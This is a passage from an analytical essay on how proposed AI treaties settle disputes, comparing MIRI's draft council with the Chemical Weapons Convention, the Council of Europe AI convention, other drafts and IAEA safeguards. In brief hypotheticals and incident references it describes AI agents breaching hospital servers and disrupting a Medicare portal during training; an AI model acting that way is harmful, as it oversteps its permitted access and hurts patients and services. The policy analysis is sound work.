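So far, neither of the two judges has been a party to the dispute. Suppose instead that the warehouse is in Nevada and China asks for the inspection. Because the Council needs consensus, the United States can block it. China could likewise block a US request to inspect a warehouse in Guizhou.

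The draft is less clear on how the Council finds a violation. Article III requires consensus for all "proactive" decisions but doesn't define the word. A decision to send inspectors is clearly proactive, and Article X separately requires consensus for it. A ruling on a past event might not be proactive, and Article III gives no other voting rule for one. MIRI's digest says the Council performs its governance functions by "unanimous consensus", which suggests that findings also need both countries' votes. The gap makes no practical difference while the Council has two members, because a majority of two is also two, but it would matter if a third country joined.

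According to the same digest, the Council may serve as a "neutral arbitrator". It could plausibly be neutral in a dispute between, say, Brazil and Indonesia. Neutrality is less plausible if the accused is a close ally of a Council member, and impossible if the dispute is between the members themselves. Judges are usually kept out of their own cases, but with two members this would leave the accused country's main rival to decide alone. Adding members would not help much under the present rule, because each would have a veto.

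The review of protective actions has the same flaw. Assuming that a finding against a protective action needs consensus, the Council could condemn the United States for destroying a Chinese data centre only if the United States agreed, although the United States would not have needed China's agreement to attack. Deadlock in the Council can therefore block inspections without preventing airstrikes, which is roughly the opposite of what one would want.

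A disagreement between the two countries is safer at declared facilities than at undeclared sites. At declared facilities, inspectors from both countries must approve any training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations before it starts, so the run does not go ahead if they disagree. At an undeclared site, a disagreement blocks the inspection, and the chips can keep running.

Scher and colleagues would probably reply that neither the United States nor China would trust a council with its security anyway. Under the draft, each country runs an independent verification effort built on its own intelligence services. The Technical Body must give both countries everything it receives or produces, unfiltered. Parties may not interfere with each other's satellites and other national technical means, or deliberately hide things from them. Several nuclear arms treaties between Washington and Moscow also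 left verification largely to the parties.

This is a fairly strong reply, because American and Chinese officials would interview AI researchers and place auditors in high-risk organisations as well as using satellites. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier work. A secret project recruiting from such a small group would risk being noticed when well-known people changed jobs or stopped publishing.

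Independent verification works less well for small sites. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably locate data centres with around 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect clusters below 100 may be quite difficult to find. The imaginary warehouse falls in the uncertain range, yet it could complete a prohibited run in under two weeks.

Good intelligence cannot settle a dispute if the two countries interpret it differently. China might be confident that a building in Nevada houses a secret training run, while the United States is equally confident that it doesn't. Both would have followed the agreement, and no third body could decide between them. China could publish its evidence, at some risk to its sources, or take protective action. Abecassis has since described the agreement as a defensive military coalition and compared it with past alliances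 of former enemies against an urgent common threat. If both governments saw superintelligence as such a threat, they would have good reason to give each other access to their facilities. But a common threat holds a coalition together best when it comes from outside, and here each member would suspect the other of creating it.

### The elected council of the September version

An earlier version of the draft, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, had a more conventional judge. It appeared in September 2025 on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that argues that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. The deadlines, the four consequences, the 24 hours for access and the cap of 20 inspections were the same, but the institutions were very different.

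| | September 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Council members | 15: five permanent, ten elected | The United States and China at first |
| Vote for an inspection | Majority | Consensus |
| Vote to find a violation | Majority, under a general rule | No separate rule |
| Body of all parties | Conference that meets at least once a year | Review conference every three years |

The draft gave the five permanent members of the UN Security Council permanent seats on the Executive Council, but no veto. An inspection needed the votes of eight of the 15 members, so neither the United States nor China could have blocked one alone. However, the Executive Council could act only if two thirds of its members, or ten, took part. An accused member could therefore have stopped it by staying away and persuading five others to do the same, though that is much harder than casting a veto.

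The September text also came closer to giving the Council a deadline, through a rule that the November version drops. Members were to seek consensus on matters of substance for 24 hours and then vote. The rule appears among provisions on technical changes, so it may not have covered disputes, but it could easily have done so.

All the parties would also have met as the Conference of the Parties, with one vote each. The Conference would have elected Council members and considered the compliance matters the Council reported, including its reviews of protective actions. The text gives the Conference no clear power to overrule the Council, but the Council would at least have had to explain its decisions to every party, including those that felt unsafe.

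Other parties would also have seen more of the evidence. If the international agency found that a declared training run broke the treaty, it would have had to give all parties enough information to judge whether they agreed. In the November version, only the United States and China have the right to see everything.

The notes to the September text acknowledge that a more centralised body like this one requires more trust, and that states may fear its most powerful members will control it. As an alternative, they suggest a narrow agreement between the United States and China that other states could join later. The November version largely adopts this suggestion, on the grounds that no agreement can work without these two countries and that a smaller group can change the rules faster.

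The September council would be the better judge because it could rule against any of its members. But the United States and China seem less likely to join it, since eight other governments could send inspectors into their most sensitive data centres. The November version requires less of these two countries and more of the other parties. As the two Council members, they can inspect any other party but cannot be inspected against their will, and they can amend the agreement without the other parties' consent. A party that objects may withdraw after 12 months' notice, but must hand over or disable all its large chip clusters during that time.

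## The Chemical Weapons Convention, where clarification and inspection have been tested

Scher and colleagues took much of their procedure from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has been in force since 1997 and bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. Its 193 parties belong to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. All parties meet in the Conference, which elects the 41 members of the Executive Council. A Director-General runs the Technical Secretariat, which employs the inspectors.

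### Ten days to explain

Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention gives a suspicious party two ways to ask for an explanation. It can write directly to the other party, which must reply within ten days with enough information to answer the doubt and an explanation of how that information resolves it. The suspicious party can also ask through the Council, which forwards the question within 24 hours. The suspected party then has ten days to answer, and the Council passes the answer on within 24 hours of receiving it.

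If the first party finds the answer inadequate, it can have the Council ask for more. The Council may then call on the Director-General to set up a group of experts, who examine the available information and submit a factual report. A party that is still dissatisfied can request a special session of the Council, which may recommend any measure it thinks appropriate. It can also request a special session of the Conference after 60 days, or sooner if the matter seems urgent. A third of all parties must support the request for a Conference session.

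Only the first round of answers has a deadline. The experts have no time limit, and this part of Article IX gives them no right to visit a site. No one is required to rule on whether an answer was sufficient, so the party that asked decides for itself. Its main remedy is to request further clarification.

### An inspection that goes ahead unless the Council stops it

The Convention encourages parties to ask questions first, but a party can request a challenge inspection at any time. It sends the request to the Council and the Director-General at the same time, with the information on which its suspicion is based. The Director-General must give the suspected party at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors reach its border.

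The Council can cancel the inspection only if three quarters of all its members (31 of 41) vote to do so within 12 hours, on the grounds that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the Convention's scope. The two parties to the dispute may not vote, but the threshold stays at 31. If both sit on the Council, nine of the other 39 members can prevent a cancellation by staying away.

Either the United States or China can prevent an inspection under the 2025 AI draft by doing nothing. To prevent one under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a suspected party would have to persuade 31 other governments to vote against the inspection within half a day.

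Once inspectors arrive at the border, the Convention's Verification Annex gives the suspected party up to 108 hours to let them into the site. With the minimum notice, five days can therefore pass between the warning and the inspection without anyone breaking the rules.

The inspectors then negotiate with the inspected party over what they will see, under an arrangement called managed access. The inspected party must make every reasonable effort to demonstrate its compliance, but it may protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. The Annex suggests removing sensitive papers, covering equipment and logging off computers. If the party withholds full access, it must make every reasonable effort to offer the inspectors another way to settle their concern.

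Managed access suits chemical plants because a sample can show whether a nerve agent is present without revealing what else the plant makes. In an AI inspection, logging off the computers would hide what the inspectors came to see. An AI agreement would need an equivalent of the chemical sample, perhaps a test that shows how much computing a training run used without exposing the model.

After the visit, the inspectors report the facts and how well the inspected party cooperated. The Council considers whether there was a breach and whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection. If the accuser did abuse that right, the Council can consider making it pay part of the cost.

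### Penalties and the Court

Under Article XII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, if a party fails to correct a problem by the Council's deadline, the Conference can withdraw some of the party's rights and privileges, such as its vote, on the Council's recommendation. For serious damage to the Convention's purpose, the Conference can recommend collective measures, which might include sanctions. It must bring particularly grave cases to the UN General Assembly and Security Council. When consensus fails, decisions of substance need two thirds of the votes cast in the Conference, or two thirds of all members (28 votes) in the Council.

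A party that loses its rights keeps all its duties, and so does everyone else, which avoids the main drawback of suspending the treaty.

*Article XIV* of the Chemical Weapons Convention covers disputes over what the treaty means or how it applies. The parties choose a peaceful method, and can go to the International Court of Justice only by mutual consent. The Council can offer to mediate and recommend a time limit. The Council or the Conference can also ask the Court for an advisory opinion if the General Assembly authorises it. The accused state cannot block the request alone, but the opinion would not bind it. *Article XI*, the annotated dispute article in the September 2025 AI draft from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, cites the Convention's Articles XII and XIV as precedents.

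### Salisbury

On 4 March 2018, someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. Eight days later, the British government identified the poison as a Novichok, a type of nerve agent the Soviet Union had developed, and gave Russia until the end of the next day to explain.

Russia objected that Britain should have used Article IX, which would have given Russia ten days to respond. Russia described the procedure fairly, but Article IX only says that parties "should, whenever possible" seek clarification first. It does not stop a government from making a public accusation.

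Britain invited the OPCW to take its own samples. On 12 April the OPCW confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical, but it did not say who had made or used it. Britain's case against Russia rested on its own police and intelligence work.

Meanwhile, Russia had called a special session of the Council for 4 April, where it proposed a joint inquiry with Britain. Six members voted for the proposal, 15 voted against and 17 abstained. Russia needed 28 votes, so an abstention had the same effect as a vote against. Britain did not want a suspect to help run the investigation, while Russia complained that it was being convicted on evidence it had not seen. The vote ruled out a joint inquiry but settled neither complaint.

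### Navalny, twice

Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader, fell ill on a flight over Siberia in August 2020 and received treatment in Germany, whose government said he too had been exposed to a Novichok. On 1 October Russia asked the OPCW to consider sending experts. *OPCW Responds to Russian Federation Request Regarding Allegations of Chemical Weapons Use* (Diplomat Magazine, 2020) reports that the Director-General replied the next day, saying a team could leave at short notice and asking Russia for further clarification. The visit never took place.

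A year later, on 5 October 2021, 45 countries put formal questions to Russia, which had ten days to answer, according to *West Pushes Russia for Answers on Navalny Poisoning* (Hennop, 2021). Two days later, Russia sent its own questions to Britain, Germany, France and Sweden under the same paragraph of Article IX, which gave them a ten-day deadline too. TASS, the Russian state news agency, called this a "counter-demarche".

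The four governments answered in notes dated 18 October, eleven days after the date on Russia's questions. The tenth day was a Sunday, and the questions may have arrived after their date because Russia had asked the OPCW to pass them on. Whether the replies were late depends on when the ten-day limit began to run.

The content of the replies was more contentious, and each side said that the reply it received was not an answer. Meduza's *Germany, UK, France, and Sweden reply to Russia's questions about Navalny's poisoning* (2021) reports that Germany and Britain accused Russia of not having answered the 45 countries. France said that its own analysis supported the same conclusions, and that it was up to Russia to investigate a crime committed on Russian territory. In a note that the OPCW (2021) circulated, Russia regretted that it had not received "any reasonable responses".

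Navalny died in a Russian prison in February 2024. On 14 February 2026 Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden said that samples from his body contained epibatidine, a poison found in the skin of an Ecuadorian frog. This time they asked for clarification through the Council:

- **5 March.** The five countries submitted their request.
- **13 March.** Russia replied, two days inside the limit, as the OPCW's *Circulation of the Response by the Russian Federation* (2026) records.
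- **4 May.** France wrote to the Council again, according to the OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524 (Dated 4 May 2026)* (2026). This was the sixtieth day after the request, the point at which an unresolved concern can go to a special session of the Conference.

Russia disputed both the evidence and the OPCW's right to consider it. Its envoy, Vladimir Tarabrin, asked how the five countries had obtained the samples and how the samples had reached Western laboratories, TASS reported in March. These are reasonable questions about any forensic evidence, but answering them could endanger whoever took the samples out of Russia. Russia also argued that epibatidine falls outside the Convention, according to Kyiv Post's *'Absurd Insinuations'*.

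The objection about scope is weak. The Convention's definition of a chemical weapon covers any toxic chemical intended for a prohibited purpose, whether or not it is listed. The UK government said in its *Statement to the 111th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* that the Director-General had confirmed that epibatidine was covered, and it called on Russia to answer the questions in full.

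RIA Novosti's *Постпред при ОЗХО опроверг утверждения о неготовности России сотрудничать* (2026) reports that in July Tarabrin denied that Russia was unwilling to cooperate and said it gave all its explanations on time. The dates support his claim about timing for the Council's March request. But a deadline can only make a state reply. An AI agreement that cut the ten-day deadline to five would get the same reply sooner, unless it also specified what an answer must contain, such as particular training logs, and let a third party judge whether the answer was complete.

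Russia has faced consequences outside the formal procedure. It lost its Executive Council seat in 2023, when it received 65 of the 66 votes it needed. TASS's *Russia remains without seat in OPCW Executive Council after losing vote* reports that its support fell to 51 votes in 2025 and 46 in November 2026. Many governments seem to have formed a negative view of Russia's conduct, although the election results do not establish who was responsible for any poisoning.

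### Syria, and the question of who did it

Syria joined the Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. Reports of further attacks followed, and in 2014 the OPCW set up a Fact-Finding Mission. The mission could determine whether someone had used a toxic chemical as a weapon, but not who had used it.

This limit made the mission easier for Syria and its allies to accept, but it also meant the mission could confirm an attack without any consequence for the attacker. In 2015 the UN Security Council created a joint UN and OPCW team that could identify those responsible. The team blamed the Syrian government for several attacks, including one with sarin on the town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate that November.

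The OPCW's members then created a replacement that no single state could veto. On 27 June 2018, a special session of the Conference voted 82 to 24 to have the Secretariat identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria. Russia argued that only the Security Council could assign such a power, and that a majority was rewriting the Convention. Russia's opponents replied that the Convention already required the Conference to ensure compliance, which it could hardly do without knowing who had broken the rules.

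In its first report, published in April 2020, the new Investigation and Identification Team found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had carried out three chemical attacks on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. This standard of proof is lower than the one required for a criminal conviction, but the team was not prosecuting anyone. By early 2026 the team had named Syrian government forces in four reports and Islamic State in one, according to an OPCW (2026) note on counter-terrorism. The finding against Islamic State makes it harder to dismiss the team as a tool against one government.

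The Council acted on the first report on 9 July 2020 (OPCW, 2026), giving Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and the facilities behind the attacks. The decision needed 28 votes and received 29, with three against and nine abstentions. Syria did not comply, and on 21 April 2021 the Conference voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend its rights to vote, stand for election to the Council and hold office.

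The suspension came just over four years after the attacks on Ltamenah, and it did not improve inspectors' access. EA WorldView reported that, months later, the Secretariat had still not been able to carry out two rounds of inspections at Syrian research sites, and that two cylinders from a deadly 2018 chlorine attack were missing.

Much of the missing evidence became accessible only after Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. The Director-General visited Damascus on 8 February 2025, the first Director-General to do so, according to an OPCW (2025) report. The Syrian Network for Human Rights (SNHR) says that the new authorities accepted the identification team's mandate. OPCW staff have since interviewed weapons experts and found equipment, munitions and facilities that Assad's government had never declared.

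Because fact-finding was separate from attribution, the Fact-Finding Mission could keep working after Russia's veto ended the first attribution team, and the second team inherited years of samples and interviews. This suggests that an AI agreement should let a technical body record that an agent entered a hospital's servers, and preserve the logs, before states agree to let it determine whose agent it was. But the agreement should also specify from the start who will make that determination. The OPCW's members had to create the second attribution team in the middle of the dispute, when every state knew whom the team was likely to accuse.

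### Why nobody has requested a challenge inspection

Chemical weapons have killed people in Syria and Britain since 2013, and the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating the treaty in the Convention's early years. Yet the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) confirms that no party has requested a challenge inspection since the Convention took effect in 1997. Nor has any party requested the Convention's other special procedure, an investigation of alleged use.

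One explanation is that the threat of inspection is enough to deter violations. The OPCW's 2022 *Update* calls both procedures "key deterrent elements" of the Convention. They may have discouraged some secret stockpiles, though nobody could count how many. But they did not deter Assad's government, so deterrence cannot explain why nobody requested an inspection in Syria after the attacks began.

The 2025 update gives a more practical reason, which is that governments have found other ways to bring in the OPCW, with missions to Germany, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine and Britain as well as Syria. Such a mission is easy to arrange when a victim invites inspectors to its own territory, as Britain did after Salisbury, but it cannot show what happened at a laboratory in the country the victim blames.

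A government may also fear that an inspection will find nothing, because the amount of poison needed to kill one person is small and easy to move. A clean report would let the accused government claim that inspectors had cleared it, and the accuser would have disclosed some of its intelligence for nothing. The accuser might also face an inspection request in return.

The American strikes on Syria fit this explanation fairly well. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) asks why the United States did not request an inspection of Syria's chemical facilities if it knew enough about them to bomb them in April 2018. OPCW inspectors had visited one of the targets, the Barzah research centre, in 2017 and reported no prohibited activity, so the United States had some reason to expect another clean report. It also wanted to punish an attack and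 destroy equipment, which an inspection would not have done.

Russia did not use the procedure either. After the attack on Khan Shaykhun, American missiles struck Shayrat, the airbase from which the United States said the Syrian aircraft had taken off. Russia and Iran wanted inspectors to visit the base. According to the Century Foundation, they proposed a new inspection arrangement that would have added Russian and other members to the existing teams, and the Council soundly defeated it. Either country could instead have requested a challenge inspection, which 31 Council members would have had to vote to block. But the Director-General would have chosen the inspectors, which suggests that Russia cared about who carried out the inspection as well as whether it happened.

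The longer challenge inspections go unused, the more extraordinary the first request will seem. The Arms Control Association (2021) therefore wants parties to establish a precedent for them. It also wants parties to specify which rights a violator risks losing. The easiest first request would probably concern a fairly minor doubt, since neither side would have much to lose from the result.

The Convention's default makes it hard for the Council to block an inspection, but it has no effect if no government requests one. The inspectors cannot request one themselves. In the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025), the Director-General said that the Secretariat could not initiate any investigation, even though allegations of chemical weapons use were growing. The AI draft is better here because its Council can propose an inspection itself. If such an inspection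 went ahead unless a large majority objected, no government would have to make the first accusation, and neither the United States nor China could block it alone.

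## AI treaties and drafts that leave disputes to negotiation

The first binding AI treaty gives no one the power to rule that a party has broken it. The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation with 46 member states, drew up this treaty, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law, and opened it for signature in September 2024. The Convention covers AI's effects on people's rights, not limits on training, but a 2023 draft that does limit training handles disputes in almost the same way.

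### A conference that can only recommend

Article 29 requires parties that disagree about the Convention's meaning or application to seek a settlement through negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice. They may use the Conference of the Parties, where every party is represented. The Conference can help them reach a friendly settlement and recommend an interpretation of the Convention. It cannot make a binding ruling, and the talks have no deadline.

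Each party also reports to the Conference on its own conduct, first within two years of joining and then periodically. It has to describe what it has done to apply the Convention to public authorities and to address risks from private companies. The report will mostly cover laws and policies, so a government could complete it truthfully without mentioning a serious incident. The Conference decides the format and could ask for more, but it has no inspectors to check the answers.

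People harmed by an AI system cannot bring a claim to the Conference, but parties must give them remedies under national law. The European Court of Human Rights hears claims under the older European Convention on Human Rights, so a victim would have to show a breach of that treaty, not the AI convention. The Court has no jurisdiction over the United States, Canada or Japan, which have signed the AI convention. *Western Powers Sign AI Treaty*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, overstates the Court's role by suggesting that it could enforce the AI convention.

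Suppose that Norway and the United States had both ratified the AI convention, and that an American company's agent disabled a Norwegian hospital's booking system. The first question would be whether an exemption applied. A party need not apply the Convention to activities that protect its national security interests, if it respects international law and its own democratic institutions. The Convention does not cover national defence. It also does not cover research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

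If an accident happened during training, like the one at Australia's Medicare portal, the first question would be whether the Convention's research exemption covered it. Norway could argue that it didn't, because closing a hospital's appointment system interferes with patients' rights. If the United States disagreed, the two governments would have to negotiate over whether the Convention applied before negotiating over whether anyone had breached it.

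The company's private status would also complicate the dispute, because each party declares how it will deal with private companies. Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, records three such declarations: Norway will apply the Convention's main principles and obligations to companies, Ukraine will take "other appropriate measures", and the European Union will rely mainly on its own AI Act. Norway therefore could not assume that the United States had accepted the same standard. It could insist only that the United States address the risks in a way that fits the Convention's purpose, and the two countries could easily disagree about what that requires.

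The Convention is not yet in force. By late October 2026, 20 states and the European Union had signed it, according to Overheid.nl, but only the EU had ratified it, a step the Council of Europe (2026) announced in May. The Convention needs five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe member states, and the EU is not a member state.

The Convention gives no court the power to rule on disputes, but general international law might do so for some pairs of parties. Britain and Japan have both signed the Convention, and both have standing declarations that accept the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. If both ratified, one could try to take the other to the Court. Standing declarations often exclude disputes that the parties have agreed to settle another way, and the accused state might object that Article 29 is such an agreement. The objection seems weak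 because Article 29 permits any peaceful means, and going to court is one. But the United States has no standing declaration, so Norway could not use this route in the hospital case.

### Two drafts from 2023

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) presents a draft treaty by Miotti and Akash Wasil. It would ban AI systems trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, the ceiling MIRI later chose for its own draft, and require states to regulate those trained with more than 10²¹. Article XII requires parties to a dispute to consult each other and try to settle it through negotiation or "other peaceful means of the parties' choice", citing Article 33 of the UN Charter. The Charter already requires states to seek a peaceful settlement of disputes likely to endanger peace, so Article XII adds little beyond covering smaller disputes.

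Miotti lists the Chemical Weapons Convention among the draft's models, but Article XII keeps only the most permissive part of that Convention's dispute article. Article XII has no council that can offer to mediate or recommend a time limit, and it does not mention the International Court of Justice.

The draft gives parties other places to take a complaint. Leaders would have a hotline for AI threats, and states would have to report suspected non-compliance. Developers would have a similar channel and the same duty. This would be an advance, since Australia learned of the Medicare breach only because OpenAI chose to report it. But neither duty has a deadline. States would also have to report to the UN Security Council anyone they suspect of building highly dangerous AI, but any permanent member could veto action. A dissatisfied party could also complain in front of all the others at a yearly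 conference in Geneva that would review how the treaty was working, though this could be perhaps eleven months after the disputed training run.

Some of the draft's terms seem likely to cause disputes. Parties must declare "large concentrations" of advanced chips, but the draft does not define "large". It is also unclear who may change the training limits. Under Article III, the parties review the main limit every year, while Article VI gives an international agency the power to adjust both limits, but the parties have only promised to negotiate the creation of that agency. If the conference lowered a limit before the agency existed, a party with a training run under way could argue that the conference lacked the authority.

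The draft would protect whistleblowers who report dangerous work to a trusted international agency or to the state where the work is happening. But until the agency exists, an engineer may have to report a secret government project to the government running it.

Miotti offers the text as a template, and the future agency could take over disputes. But states would then have accepted the ban, and perhaps made the first accusations, before designing the agency that would judge them. Any accused government would have a reason to argue for a weak agency.

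*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews several other proposals, including Tolga Bilge's 2023 Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation. The treaty would allow only a Joint AI Safety Laboratory to train models using more than 10²³ operations, and would ban training above 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations for everyone. If several countries staffed the laboratory, they could watch its training runs directly and would have fewer facts to dispute. They could still disagree over which models the laboratory should train and whether one of the countries was secretly training a rival model elsewhere.

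### When two safety institutes disagree

Scholefield and colleagues also propose their own treaty, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Developing a model with more than a set amount of training compute would require audits of the model and of the developer's information security and governance. An international network of AI safety institutes, mostly government bodies that test advanced models, would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

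Safety institutes have more technical expertise than a conference of diplomats, but they can still disagree. Suppose the British institute concludes that a new American model could help a beginner make a biological weapon, and the American institute runs its own tests and concludes it couldn't. Both may have done competent work. Scholefield and colleagues note that changing the prompts used in a test can significantly affect a model's score. They also cite the British institute's warning that current evaluations cannot certify a system as safe.

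The two institutes might even agree on the scores but disagree about how much risk is acceptable, which is partly a political question. Scholefield and colleagues, citing the researcher Righetti, note that a model that answers biology questions correctly may still be unable to guide a non-expert through laboratory work.

The network's decision rule would therefore matter a great deal. If any one institute could order a pause, the most cautious government could halt development everywhere, and a government whose companies had fallen behind might order a pause for competitive reasons. If a pause required unanimity, the developer's home institute could block it. A majority vote would avoid both problems, but its fairness would depend on who belonged to the network. Scholefield and colleagues' early 2025 list of countries and blocs with such institutes includes Britain, the United States, the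 EU, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada, but not China.

The burden of proof determines what happens while the institutes disagree. Righetti assumes that policymakers will have to show that a model is dangerous, and recommends tests that would leave little doubt, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a bioweapon. If policymakers bear that burden, development would probably continue during a disagreement. Miotti and Wasil would instead make developers provide "affirmative evidence of safety", so an unresolved objection from a competent institute would be a good reason to keep the model paused. Their approach is the safer default, but it gives institutes more power to delay a foreign competitor.

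### The World AI Cooperation Organization

In July 2026, 29 states signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed a year earlier. Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body* lists Russia, Brazil, Serbia and Cuba among them. By November there were 38 founding members and China had become the first to approve the agreement, according to a foreign ministry briefing reported by the Chinese business news outlet Yicai (2026). The Russian government has since accepted it, the news agency Tatar-inform (2026) reports. The agreement takes effect after three ratifications.

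Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, describes two organs, a Council of all members and a Secretariat. He mentions no dispute clause, though his commentary does not cover every article. He explains how the Council makes decisions, which would matter if a member brought a complaint there. Two thirds of the members must attend, and they seek consensus. If they cannot reach it "after every effort has been exhausted", two thirds of those present and voting can decide. An accused member would have no veto, but it could delay a vote by insisting that more could be done to reach consensus.

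If the organisation had 29 members, 20 would have to attend and 14 of them could carry a decision. Magliveras is more worried about its early days, when it may have only three members. He calculates that one vote could then be enough, but two members would have to attend, and two thirds of two rounds up to two votes. Even so, if China, Russia and one other state were the only members, China and Russia could outvote the third on everything.

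For now, members would have little to dispute. The organisation's purposes include addressing AI risks together, but its listed functions cover only civilian AI and are mostly cooperative, such as helping members build AI capacity and aligning their technical standards. Magliveras thinks the organisation might later produce legally binding principles without a new treaty. The Council might then have to consider complaints about companies that help fund the organisation, because the agreement permits corporate contributions. The Council must approve these contributions, and they may not distort the organisation's purposes.

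Neither agreement would cover a dispute between the United States and China, because the United States signed only the Council of Europe convention and China signed only the Shanghai agreement.

### Agents that interpret the treaty themselves

*Treaty-Following AI*, an article published by the Institute for Law & AI, proposes that states build compliance into the AI agents they deploy. Such an agent would follow its user's instructions unless they required it to violate a particular treaty. States often resist intrusive monitoring because it can expose secrets, and with these agents they might accept a less intrusive kind. They would still need a way to verify that each other's agents had this design.

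An AI agent bound by a treaty would have to interpret it whenever it acted. For example, if a treaty forbade agents to infiltrate another country's essential data networks, and an agent found an unlocked file server at a foreign health agency, it would decide within seconds whether opening the files counted as infiltration, a question two governments could spend months on.

The article considers two ways to guide these decisions. Agents could apply the rules in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which base interpretation on a term's ordinary meaning in context and the treaty's purpose. Alternatively, states could write special rules of interpretation and create an arbitral or judicial body for the treaty. The Vienna Convention rules would not be enough on their own, because two agents could apply them and reach different answers, just as two lawyers can. A tribunal could choose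 between those answers, but its ruling would usually come after the agent had acted, and states would then have to update their agents to follow it.

The proposal is more helpful on attribution. It argues that international law should treat such an agent's acts as those of the state that deployed it, which would prevent a government from blaming its own software. But it does not cover agents deployed by private companies, and the agents in the 2026 incidents came from such companies.

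### Are thin clauses worth it?

Negotiators have a good reason to leave out a judge, since states may refuse to join if they expect one. ENSURED, a research project on global governance, says the Council of Europe convention contains "trade-offs made to achieve consensus". Private negotiation also lets a government admit to another that one of its laboratories made a mistake, and agree to correct it, without a public confession. In the formal exchange of questions about Alexei Navalny's poisoning, by contrast, each side wrote its replies partly for an audience.

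Two years after it opened for signature, the Council of Europe convention has one ratification and is not in force, even though its dispute clause demands almost nothing. Governments must have other reasons for holding back, so a somewhat stronger clause might have deterred fewer of them than negotiators feared.

The lack of a deadline favours the party breaking the rules. In the earlier example of the undeclared warehouse, 1,000 chips could complete a prohibited training run in under 12 days, which is barely enough time for two foreign ministries to arrange a meeting.

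Without a finding, the injured party will also struggle to suspend the treaty for a material breach. It could even lose the right to invoke the breach after a year of quiet talks, if it otherwise treated the agreement as working normally.

Private settlements disadvantage other parties by leaving them no record to use. Two governments might agree that merging two models counts as a single training run, and two others might later agree that it doesn't. A small state in a third dispute would know of neither settlement and would have to bargain with a larger state over a question that others had already negotiated.

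A treaty could fix much of this without creating a body to rule on disputes. It could require written notice of every dispute and an answer within ten days, as in the Chemical Weapons Convention. It could also require the two sides to publish any interpretation they agree on, while letting them keep the facts secret. Few governments willing to negotiate would have grounds to object, because they would still control the outcome.

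An AI treaty that leaves disputes to negotiation could also let willing states accept arbitration. Saudi Arabia proposed a clause like this in UN talks on an environmental treaty. Parties would negotiate first, but any party could declare, when it joined or later, that it accepted arbitration with others that had made the same declaration. The United States and China would probably not make that declaration in an AI treaty. Smaller states could, and their cases would gradually show how arbitrators interpret shared terms such as "training run".

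## Nuclear safeguards and the Iran deal, with board findings and automatic penalties

Nuclear safeguards agreements go further than a voluntary arbitration clause. Almost every country without nuclear weapons has agreed to binding arbitration with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks whether governments are diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons. But arbitrators are not allowed to review one of the IAEA's most serious findings, that it cannot rule out a diversion.

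Iran has tested this design for two decades. It has also tested a second one, the 2015 nuclear deal, which was written for Iran alone. Under that deal, UN sanctions would return automatically after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them off.

### What the Board decides and what arbitrators decide

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires its members without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA inspections. The IAEA's model agreement for these inspections, INFCIRC/153, requires each country to keep accounts of its nuclear material. Inspectors check the accounts with their own measurements, then state how much material is unaccounted for and how accurate that figure is.

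The Director General reports problems to the Board of Governors, which has 35 member countries. Under paragraph 19, the Board can act if it finds that the IAEA is "not able to verify" that no material has gone to nuclear weapons. The Board does not have to find that the country built a weapon, or even that any material is missing, so a country can fail the test by keeping inspectors out.

The Board must first give the country every reasonable opportunity to reassure it. The Board can then report the country to the UN Security Council, and can also cut off nuclear assistance or suspend the country's IAEA membership privileges.

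In other disputes, either side can ask for consultations about what the agreement means or how it applies. The country can also put such a question to the Board and join the discussion. If that fails, either side can demand arbitration. Each side picks one arbitrator, and those two choose a third. If an appointment takes more than 30 days, either side can ask the President of the International Court of Justice to make it. Two of the three arbitrators must agree on a decision, which binds both sides.

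If a country and the IAEA disagree on whether the country must declare some uranium in a closed laboratory, arbitrators could settle the dispute. But if the IAEA cannot account for ten kilograms of enriched uranium and the Board makes a finding under paragraph 19, arbitrators cannot review the finding or the Board's response to it.

The model agreement does not give a reason for this exclusion, but speed was probably the main one. Choosing the arbitrators could take two months, and they would then set their own procedure, with no deadline for a ruling. Safeguards are meant to detect a diversion in time to respond, and a country that had diverted material would have an incentive to ask for arbitration first. Paragraph 18 addresses the same danger by letting the Board demand immediate action from the country if it decides that the action is "essential and urgent", even while a dispute procedure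 is under way.

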